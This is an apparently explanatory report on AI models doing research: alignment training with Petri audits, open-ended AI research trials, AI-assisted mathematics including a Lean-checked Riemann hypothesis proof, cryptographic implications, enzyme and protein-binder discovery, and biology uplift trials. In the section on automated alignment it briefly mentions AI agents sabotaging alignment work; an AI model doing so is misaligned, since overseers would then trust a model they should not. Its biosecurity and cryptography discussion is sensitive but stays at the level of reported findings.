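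In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within about 60 hours it found about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the distance to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison is much too generous, because Petri was the target this time and so was no longer an independent check, and because the audit covered only the ten chosen failures, while production training has to deal with many others. The result does show that a weaker model can do useful safety training on a stronger one, which is roughly what the companies hope for.

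### Two papers that their readers rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on research questions with no score to optimize. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper asked how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other asked how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that no longer resembles its training data. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. Members of the teams that wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

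The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to repair the supporting software, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas, but they scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

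The agents mostly lacked judgement about what to do when an idea failed. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other dismissed six approaches within 14 hours on the basis of small experiments, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

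AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses while there was still time to fix them. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but uninteresting. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also ignored the page limit, so the conference would have rejected the papers without review.

A repeat of the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software went wrong in similar ways, except that this agent used its whole budget in just over two days. A fault in the original software is therefore a less likely explanation. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they were known sceptics of imminent runaway AI progress. These limitations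 cast more doubt on whether the result generalises than on the judgement that the papers were poor.

Kirgis and colleagues could not test the usefulness of Anthropic's stronger model, Fable 5, because Anthropic limits its abilities in frontier AI research as a safeguard.

### Research without a score

Opus 4.8 did the research in both of the last two studies, so a difference between models can't explain why it did so much better in the first. The obvious explanation is that the first study scored each idea. In Chen and colleagues' setup, testing a bad idea takes half an hour and gives a bad score, so an agent with poor judgement can do well by trying 150 things. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too small.

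However, the second study also set a much higher standard. It required a paper fit for a top conference, on a question that took people months, which is a harder target than an idea nobody was allowed to test. These two studies alone can't show how much of the difference is due to the missing score. The circuit and auditing results loosely fit the same pattern.

If the explanation is mostly right, it matters more for alignment than for many other fields. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to supervise. For example, somebody has to decide whether a set of safety tests would catch a model that hides its goals, and there may be no way to check the answer before people rely on it. They set aside the possibilities that AI agents sabotage the work or that nobody finds a solution,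 and argue that even honest, capable agents could make systematic errors that neither the agents nor the humans notice. People would then trust a model they shouldn't.

One reply is that researchers can break hard questions into parts that a computer can score. Auditing games already do this by testing whether an agent finds a flaw that researchers planted, which can be checked against a known answer, unlike the broader question of whether a model is safe. Anthropic also hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will help train agents to judge vaguer work, and suggests that running very many experiments may make up for a lack of research taste. On this view, people would spend their time designing good tests, and agents would do most of the remaining work.

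This is a good plan for a fair amount of alignment work, and the August study is a decent example of it. But somebody still has to choose the parts and show that solving them solves the original problem, and no score measures whether they have done that correctly. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single test, the improvement did not generalise. They could see this only because they had other tests to compare it with, and no such tests exist for a failure that nobody has thought of yet.

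Generating many papers and picking the best doesn't solve the problem either. A computer can pick the best of 150 scored methods in seconds, but experts would have to read 150 unscored papers. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because grading took so much expert time. AI reviewers could perhaps do the reading instead. They rejected both papers, which were bad, but the study included no good ones, so it is unclear whether they would have recognised one.

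## Mathematics from olympiad problems to new proofs

Kirgis and colleagues needed experts to judge every AI-written paper in their study. In mathematics a computer can do much of the judging, because a program can check a complete proof written in a suitable language. Progress has been fast. In July 2024 the best AI systems fell just short of a gold medal in a contest for school pupils. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Very little of this work could hurt anyone directly, and the main exception is cryptography.

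### Olympiad problems

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) have two sessions of four and a half hours, on separate days, to write full proofs for six problems worth 42 points in total. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points, one short of gold. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

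A year later, an experimental general-purpose language model from OpenAI scored 35 points, enough for gold. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model worked within the contest's time limits, without internet access, code or other tools, and that three former IMO winners graded its ordinary-language proofs. OpenAI ran this test itself, but the contest's own graders gave Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think the same score that month, so there is little reason to doubt the result. Prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 below 20%, though their criteria were slightly stricter.

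The main advance was that a model could reason for hours without software to keep it on track. But unlike research problems, olympiad problems are chosen because a talented teenager can solve them in an afternoon.

### FrontierMath and its faulty answers

Epoch AI built FrontierMath to test much harder mathematics without human grading. Mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems, each with a definite answer, such as a large number. A program checks the model's answers against the answer key. The problems were designed so that guessing would almost never work. Tier 4, the hardest part, had 50 research-level problems when Epoch released it in July 2025. The best model at the time scored about 5%, or two or three problems.

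In June 2026 Epoch published a second version of FrontierMath. It addressed errors in 42% of all problems, including some wrong answers in the answer key, and left 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 in September, missing about one problem. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that the model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

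The correction explains little of this rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and models got no credit on any of them, a score of 5% on the whole set would be about 9% on the sound problems, far below 97.6%.

OpenAI's funding of the test is a more serious concern. The Decoder notes that the funding became public only after OpenAI had achieved a record score on FrontierMath. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, which is a good reason to distrust a small lead by an OpenAI model. The format also has an inherent limit, because a model can sometimes find the right number by spotting a pattern in small cases without being able to prove that the pattern continues, and in research the proof is usually what matters.

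### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so exactly that a computer can check it. Such a system is called a proof assistant. Take the claim that 2 + 2 = 4. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and a "next number" operation, S, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1). Two rules define addition:

a + 0 = a

a + S(b) = S(a + b)

Then 2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4. Every step applies a rule that Lean already has. A serious proof may need millions of steps, each relying on a definition, a rule of logic or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel checks them in the same mechanical way and rejects the proof if any step fails. It doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the steps, or how many failed attempts the model made first.

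Authors rarely start from nothing, because a shared library called Mathlib already contains a great many definitions and theorems.

An author can still get a false claim past Lean by assuming something unproved, so people checking a proof look at the list of assumptions it relies on. They may also check it with several independently written programs, in case one has a bug.

The hardest error for software to catch is a formal statement that doesn't express the intended theorem. In Lean, for example, 1/0 is 0 by convention, and an author who forgets this may prove something easy that only looks like the hard problem. A statement can also be true only because its conditions are impossible. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. A computer can confirm that the proof matches the statement, but a person has to decide whether the statement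 is the right one. This is easier because the statement is often short even when the proof is very long.

### From one open problem to 722 manuscripts

In December 2025 the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem in algebraic geometry without human help, using techniques from a different part of that field. His paper labelled each paragraph as written by a human or by AI and included some Lean proofs, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. Peer review was still pending.

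In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had resolved a famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points on a flat surface. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium problems, including this one.

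The Navier–Stokes result also started a dispute over credit. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof, and critics accused OpenAI of bullying them. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the pair announced a stronger result on November 20. Journalists now count the problem as solved, but their judgment is weaker evidence than a machine check or a referee's report. The Clay Institute can't have settled the matter yet, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

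On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, all from a model it did not name or make available. Mathematicians call the release "The Drop". OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each with a main result, its consequences and sometimes a second proof, according to Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques*. Only some manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results in those without one might have problems. Until specialists have read the manuscripts without Lean proofs, they are best treated as promising claims.

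OpenAI disclosed that the model attempted about 4,000 open problems, a figure few people report, and it published a family for roughly 9% of them. Each published result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro on average. If failed attempts took as long, each family required about 32 hours of thinking in total, which is little for a new theorem.

That success rate depends heavily on which problems OpenAI picked. Epoch AI's set of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős is better for comparing models. The problems and the budget for each are fixed, so a developer can't improve its score by choosing easier problems or spending more on the promising ones.

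A week before the release, an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study had asked AI companies to publish the names of their models and the prompts they used, to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and not to treat mathematical results as marketing. OpenAI followed only part of this advice. Outsiders can check its theorems, but without access to the model they can't repeat the work or find out how often the model would succeed on their own problems.

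### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. Mathematicians already knew that the zeros other than the negative even integers have real parts between 0 and 1. They could also exclude zeros from a thin margin at the edge of that strip, but the margin narrowed towards nothing as the imaginary part grew.

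One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed that there are no zeros beyond 7/8, which leaves a margin of constant width. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, said it would have immediately earned a human the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the whole hypothesis, and of a generalised version for a wider family of functions. He published it as a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more than all the Lean code that humans have ever written, according to Understanding AI. A day later two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib certified that both the statement and the proof of the original hypothesis were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations used several checking programs,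 two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

A mathematician named Sutherland carried out especially thorough checks, which HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes:

- He compiled all 175,187 files without errors.
- Three independent checkers accepted the proof, one of them in just over three minutes.
- The proof used only Lean's three standard assumptions, so it did not assume the hypothesis itself.
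- The theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.
- He could use the proof to derive other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at once. That is slightly too strong, since every checker would also accept a valid proof of a misstated theorem. But Mathlib's statement is short, and other people wrote it years before this proof existed. It says that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because zeta has no value there, but Lean has to assign it one. Sutherland's last two checks leave very little doubt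 about the statement.

The proof also implies OpenAI's October claim. If all of these zeros have real part 1/2, none has real part greater than 7/8, so OpenAI's theorem is true even if OpenAI's own argument contains a mistake.

Claude's share of the proof is harder to verify. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes the letter in which Alpöge says he brought together two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right version of the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he doesn't yet understand all the mathematics. This is one enthusiastic employee's account, from the week his company went public, but he had little reason to play down his own part in such a famous proof.

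Anthropic's project took about six weeks. Alpöge's timeline begins with an AI-written result that OpenAI announced on October 6, and that result may have prompted the project. He used an internal version of Claude that most mathematicians can't access.

People might have proved the hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a draft of more than 900 pages, written without AI help, with colleagues months earlier. He says it is far from ready and has a number of problems, so it is weak evidence that a human proof was close.

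Hardly anyone expected a proof this soon. Thirty-five days earlier, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested it would come in 2050. The forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was about 2035. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

### More theorems than anyone can read

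Hundreds of papers and books derive results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Those results no longer depend on an unproved assumption, which immediately benefits number theory and is unusually clear evidence that AI models are useful for research.

Mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so they wanted more from a proof than the answer. Tao has said that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's proof may well contain both, but it is still too long and rough for anyone to know how far its ideas will apply to other problems. James Maynard, a Fields Medallist at Oxford, was excited by the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

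The same problem came up with AI-written code, which piled up faster than people could review it. With a proof checker, people no longer have to check a proof's correctness themselves, but they still have to extract the ideas, decide which theorems matter and choose new questions. Models may start to help with that too. thezvi mentions an OpenAI paper that may build new theory instead of solving an existing problem, though a dispute over missing citations casts doubt on that reading.

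Frontier models became much more useful in mathematics between 2024 and 2026. Their work in the field posed almost no danger, because mathematical proofs, such as those about prime numbers, don't directly harm people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, is nonetheless alarmed. He argues that whatever made a model good enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis should make models very good at any task with a definite test, including parts of AI development. Understanding AI considers the possibility that this ability extends little beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. The alignment studies fit a position between these two, since agents did well when a computer could score each idea and badly on open-ended questions. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger for work like making training code faster than for deciding what to research.

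### The exception in cryptography

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA, for example, which protects much of the secure internet, would fail if someone found a practical way to factor very large numbers. A new method for solving such a problem can be both good mathematics and a weapon, and using it requires no laboratory. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not such a method, since it doesn't make factoring easier and cryptographers had long been willing to assume the hypothesis was true.

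In a joint statement on December 2, 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it. They still want industry to upgrade quickly, because they expect criminals and foreign adversaries to use such AI models too.

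The NSA sounded more worried in a separate notice that day to operators of classified and military systems, calling the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" (quoted in Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). The two judgements are compatible because adversaries already collect encrypted data hoping to read it later, so even a weakness that takes ten years to exploit threatens data that must stay secret that long.

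The agencies' joint statement was much milder than some of the coverage. For example, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) opens with a government warning that models are getting closer to cracking the encryption behind all of modern life. The experts Geller cites saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to upgrade soon.

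Two days before the statement, Anthropic had published a relevant discovery about lattice cryptography. This family of methods is important in post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one type of lattice. It shared the work with outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten*, the attack would need a quantum computer, and the outside reviewers considered such threats largely hypothetical for now.

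It isn't clear that this was the discovery the agencies meant. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA referred to several companies and left its lattice-based standards unchanged. Its guidance told operators to remove several older methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but didn't say that anyone had broken them. If Anthropic's result were the main concern, moving people towards lattices would be an odd response. An unpublished weakness in an older method would fit the advice better, but so would a decision to speed up a transition already under way. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which it was.

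Even on the mildest reading, the gap between evidence of usefulness and evidence of danger is far narrower in cryptography than in the rest of mathematics, because a research result in cryptography can also be evidence of danger. Under the developers' policies, such results would presumably count towards cybersecurity, and thezvi notes that OpenAI already rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in that category.

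Replacing encryption is slow. An executive order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to protect their most important systems with post-quantum methods for exchanging keys, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish the transition. The agencies say they have sped up the effort since then.

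## AI help with discoveries in the natural sciences

Testing a claim about a virus or a drug takes an experiment, not a proof checker, and the experiment may take weeks and still give an unclear answer. The work has roughly five stages: choosing a question, designing a way to answer it, carrying out the experiment, interpreting the results, and having other people repeat it. By autumn 2026, models could do much of the design and some of the interpretation. People still did most of the laboratory work, and most of the best-known results had not been independently replicated.

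### The enzymes Claude found in viruses

Biologists use reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in many laboratory methods. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new system built around one of these enzymes in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. A partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA sequences sit beside the gene for the enzyme. The row looks a bit like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), Claude had "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists.

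People chose the type of enzyme that AI agents would search for and gave the agents five examples, Zimmer reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*. About 950 agents running Claude Mythos 5 then searched public databases for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 and narrowed those down to 20, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*.

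The instructions mentioned partner genes but not repeats. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* describes how one agent sent another to check the DNA just in front of an odd group of these genes. The second agent read the raw letters and noticed a short sequence repeating. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps, compared them with known systems and wrote a report for people to review.

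Anthropic's scientists did all the laboratory work. They found that cells copy the row of repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. Earlier published measurements from one phage showed that, 15 minutes after infection, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of all the RNA copied from the phage's DNA. The repeats therefore probably have a function, but nobody knows what it is. The team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active, and the system lacks the genes that do the cutting in CRISPR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the system could be a new gene-editing mechanism, but this is still a guess. Biologists first noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987 and didn't have a CRISPR editing tool until 2012.

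The find was also lucky. When Anthropic ran the whole search ten more times, the agents nearly always came across the same group of enzymes, but they never read the DNA in front of the genes and so missed the repeats. When researchers gave the best models the sequence, they recognised the pattern in at least 90% of attempts. Telling agents to read the neighbouring DNA might make such finds routine, but somebody has to know that it's worth reading.

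### Four years of earlier work

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had not published any of this work, but Mestre had used Claude for three years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes.

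Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he told CNN he could not show that Anthropic took the work. He raised the possibility that his drafts had ended up in Claude's training data, but thought it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists had more prior knowledge, and gave more direction, than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

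A 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described one of these enzymes and the non-coding DNA beside it, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. Anthropic went further by recognising the repeats in that DNA, connecting them to the partner gene and proposing that the three parts form a family. If Mestre's drafts contain what he says they do, his group found the system before Claude did, whether or not Claude found it independently.

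On balance, the public evidence is against a leak. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues trace the discovery to an agent reading the DNA itself, and to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The ten failed searches are also evidence against a leak, because a model that had learned the location of the repeats from Mestre's drafts would presumably have looked there more than once in eleven tries. But all this evidence comes from Anthropic, and a faint memory of the drafts could have helped the model without showing up in the evidence.

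Mestre's other explanation is harder to dismiss. According to Zimmer, Anthropic's report did not include the exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that its lead author came from the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Choosing reverse transcriptases and asking about their partner genes was a strong starting point, and a less expert team using the same agents might have searched a less interesting area.

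### Proteins that stick to a target

The protein-design campaign in Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) is better evidence, because Anthropic counted the failures and two outside laboratories made and tested the designs. Anthropic tested whether Claude could design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many drugs work by binding to a target, and finding a binder has traditionally taken a specialist weeks or months.

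People picked the targets and wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long technical report. Claude then worked for one or two days without scientific guidance. It chose where the designs should attach to each target, ran specialist design programs that other researchers had built, and selected 30 designs per target. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound. Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets, and none of its 90 designs for the other target worked. Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because the protein clumped and the results were inconclusive.

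The success rate was about 27%, whereas Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10% to 15%. At 27%, a laboratory has to make fewer than four designs on average to get one binder, compared with eight at 12.5%, the middle of the usual range. But some of the difference may come from the choice of targets, because the usual rate is based on a public database of other people's campaigns, many of them against different targets.

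Anthropic also compared Claude with entrants in an open competition to design binders for a protein called RBX1. About nine of the 245 entries (3.7%) worked, compared with 40% of Mythos Preview's designs. Mythos Preview's top-ranked design also bound more tightly than the winning entry, which is impressive. The difference in success rates is less impressive because 3.7% is the average for everyone who entered, and Claude could use up to 2,500 hours of a high-end AI chip on each target, while entrants may have had far less.

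None of this was a new biological finding, and a binder is only the first step towards a drug. But the models did help with a real research task, and Anthropic considered the same skill dangerous enough to withhold. In August 2026 it still did not let general users of Claude Fable 5 do protein design and similar work, though it was preparing an access programme for scientists. Researchers could still use the Opus models, including Opus 4.8, whose designs had bound 22.6% of the time in the campaign.

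### An answer the scientists already had

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, is a group of agents built on Gemini that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them against each other. Its best-known test came from José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London, who had spent about a decade working out how certain stretches of viral-looking DNA had spread into many species of bacteria. Their answer, supported by experiments they had not yet published, was that the DNA builds its own virus shells and fits them with tails from various phages, which lets it enter new species.

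Penadés gave the co-scientist the question and some background. Two days later it returned a ranked list of hypotheses, with the team's own answer at the top. People had chosen the question and done the experiments, so the model contributed only the idea. The answer's rank on the list is the only quantitative result to report.

Because the team had not published the answer, this was a fairer test than an exam. But the background included a 2023 paper in which the same team had already described these elements taking tails from phages. Penadés has said that the pieces were all in print and that the system put them together. That is useful, though a good colleague might have done the same in a short conversation. The co-scientist's two days of work did not replace the team's ten years of research, since most of those years went into experiments that showed the idea was right. We also can't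 tell from one question how often the system's top-ranked idea is wrong.

### GPT-5 and a cloning recipe

In December 2025 OpenAI published a test in which GPT-5 had to improve a standard protocol for molecular cloning, a routine way of joining pieces of DNA and putting them into bacteria, which then copy them. Scientists at Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, carried out the changes GPT-5 suggested and returned the results, which the model used to suggest more changes. After several rounds, the same amount of DNA gave 79 times as many correct clones as the original protocol.

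The most original change, adding two proteins that help matching ends of DNA find each other, produced a gain of about 2.6 times. Most of the remaining gain came from a much simpler change, concentrating the bacteria before adding the DNA. OpenAI presented the combination of proteins as new, though biologists had long known what each one does.

As with Anthropic's training-code test, the size of the gain depends heavily on the starting point. A laboratory that already prepares its bacteria well would gain less than 79-fold, and many projects need only a handful of correct clones. OpenAI had invested in Red Queen Bio, so a laboratory with no stake in the outcome still needs to repeat the test. Even so, the result is good evidence that a model can use experimental results to choose the next experiment.

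### Where the help falls

| Result | Question | Design | Laboratory work | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus enzymes | People chose the enzyme type, Claude the candidate | Claude designed the database search | Anthropic's scientists | Claude spotted the repeats; people interpreted the experiments |
| Protein binders | People | Claude | Two outside laboratories | The laboratories measured binding |
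| Phage tails | People | The co-scientist proposed the explanation; people had designed the tests | Imperial College | People |
| Cloning recipe | People | GPT-5 | Red Queen Bio | GPT-5, between rounds |

Models have made further progress in interpreting experimental results. Robin, a system from FutureHouse, includes an agent that analyses laboratory data and proposes follow-up experiments, according to Clinical Laboratory International. In the main result, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Robin suggested an existing eye drug as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. People carried out the experiments in cells.

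The table has no replication stage. The closest thing to a replication is Mestre's complaint. If his group and Claude did find the same repeats independently, that is decent evidence that the system is real, though it weakens Anthropic's claim to have discovered it.

### Faster ideas and slow experiments

If designing a molecule takes three weeks and testing it takes five, a project that needs three rounds takes 24 weeks. If a model cuts each design stage to two days, the project still takes about 16 weeks, because testing takes as long as before. If better designs also reduce the number of rounds to two, it takes under 11 weeks.

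A laboratory that already has more ideas than it can test gains little from a model's extra ideas, unless the model can also identify the good ones. A model therefore helps an experimental scientist most by being right more often, so Claude's success rate with binders matters more than its speed.

In Anthropic's own chemistry example, Claude Opus 5 took raw instrument files for one sample and, in 23 minutes, returned a written report and results that matched a contract laboratory's. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, but its staff had spent only about two minutes of hands-on work processing each spectrum of the type that took Claude 23 minutes. Most of the four days was presumably waiting, so analysis time may matter little, and a laboratory could also reduce the wait by scheduling its work differently.

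Robots could speed up the experiments themselves. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of one way of making proteins by 40%. Every experiment in that project used the same equipment and produced a numerical result. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that robots are still far from handling the fiddly, one-off jobs that a good student does almost by instinct. Robots also can't shorten the time cells take to grow.

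### Studies of working scientists

These cases are all successes that someone chose to publish, so a study with a comparison group would be stronger evidence than any of them. The best-known such study, a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, claimed that materials scientists who were randomly given an AI tool discovered 44% more materials. In May 2025, MIT said that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and that nobody should rely on them.

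Kusumegi and colleagues published a more trustworthy study in *Science* in December 2025. They used the wording of about two million preprints to detect when scientists began writing with language models, then compared those scientists' output with that of similar authors who hadn't. Adopters posted roughly a third more papers on arXiv, which is mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more on the biology site bioRxiv. Adoption wasn't random, so some of the increase may be due to scientists starting to use AI when they had a lot to write up. The number of papers is also a poor measure of research progress, because those written with AI were often polished but weak. The study is fairly good evidence that models speed up writing, but it provides little evidence about experiments, and its data end in mid-2024, before any of the models discussed here were released.

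### What would count as strong evidence

A convincing study would decide in advance which problems the model is given, how many of its ideas the laboratory will test and what counts as a success. Specialists would propose ideas for the same problems, and the people doing the experiments wouldn't know which ideas came from whom. The researchers would report every failure, and a laboratory with no stake in the result would repeat the successful experiments. Anthropic's binder campaign meets some of these conditions, with a set number of designs per target, published data and outside testing, but it lacks a matched human team and independent replication.

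The main obstacle is the number of experiments needed. If 10% of the specialists' ideas work and 20% of the model's do, a study needs about 200 ideas from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is feasible for protein binders, which a contract laboratory can test by the hundred, but close to impossible when each idea takes a year to test in mice.

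## Trials of what people can do in biology with AI

Small numbers also limit the trials in which people do biology with AI. The comparison group in these trials can use the internet but not AI. In tasks done on a computer, beginners with AI have often done much better than those without it. In the one large trial in a real laboratory, which used models from mid-2025, beginners with AI completed the main work about as rarely as those without it.

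### One experiment for students and attackers

Because it would be unethical to ask volunteers to make a weapon, researchers running laboratory trials give them harmless tasks that require similar skills, such as growing human cells. If AI helps beginners with these tasks, it should also help biology students, and it might help an attacker with a student's level of skill.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose reporting the result as a ratio:

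U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A U of 2 means that people do twice as well with the model. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has created a new ability. They also want researchers to test the model alone, because a participant who copies the model's answer can seem to have become more capable.

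In safety work, missing a real effect is worse than a false alarm, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase that would matter for safety, for example a fivefold increase. If a trial finds no significant difference, they recommend checking whether the data rule out an increase of that size.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, though half were from biological fields and probably knew some of the theory. They had 39 four-hour sessions.

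All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with their safety classifiers off. For the last two weeks, the group could also use GPT-5.

Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions beyond safety training. They had to find their own methods and choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

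Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that stands in for building a virus from its genetic code. The researchers had registered their main question in advance, which was how many people would complete all three. The percentages in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* correspond to these numbers of people:

| Task | Succeeded with AI (of 77) | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) |
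|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 63 | 59 |
| Growing human cells (core) | 53 | 42 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 | 14 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 14 | 9 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 |
| **All three core tasks** | **4** | **5** |

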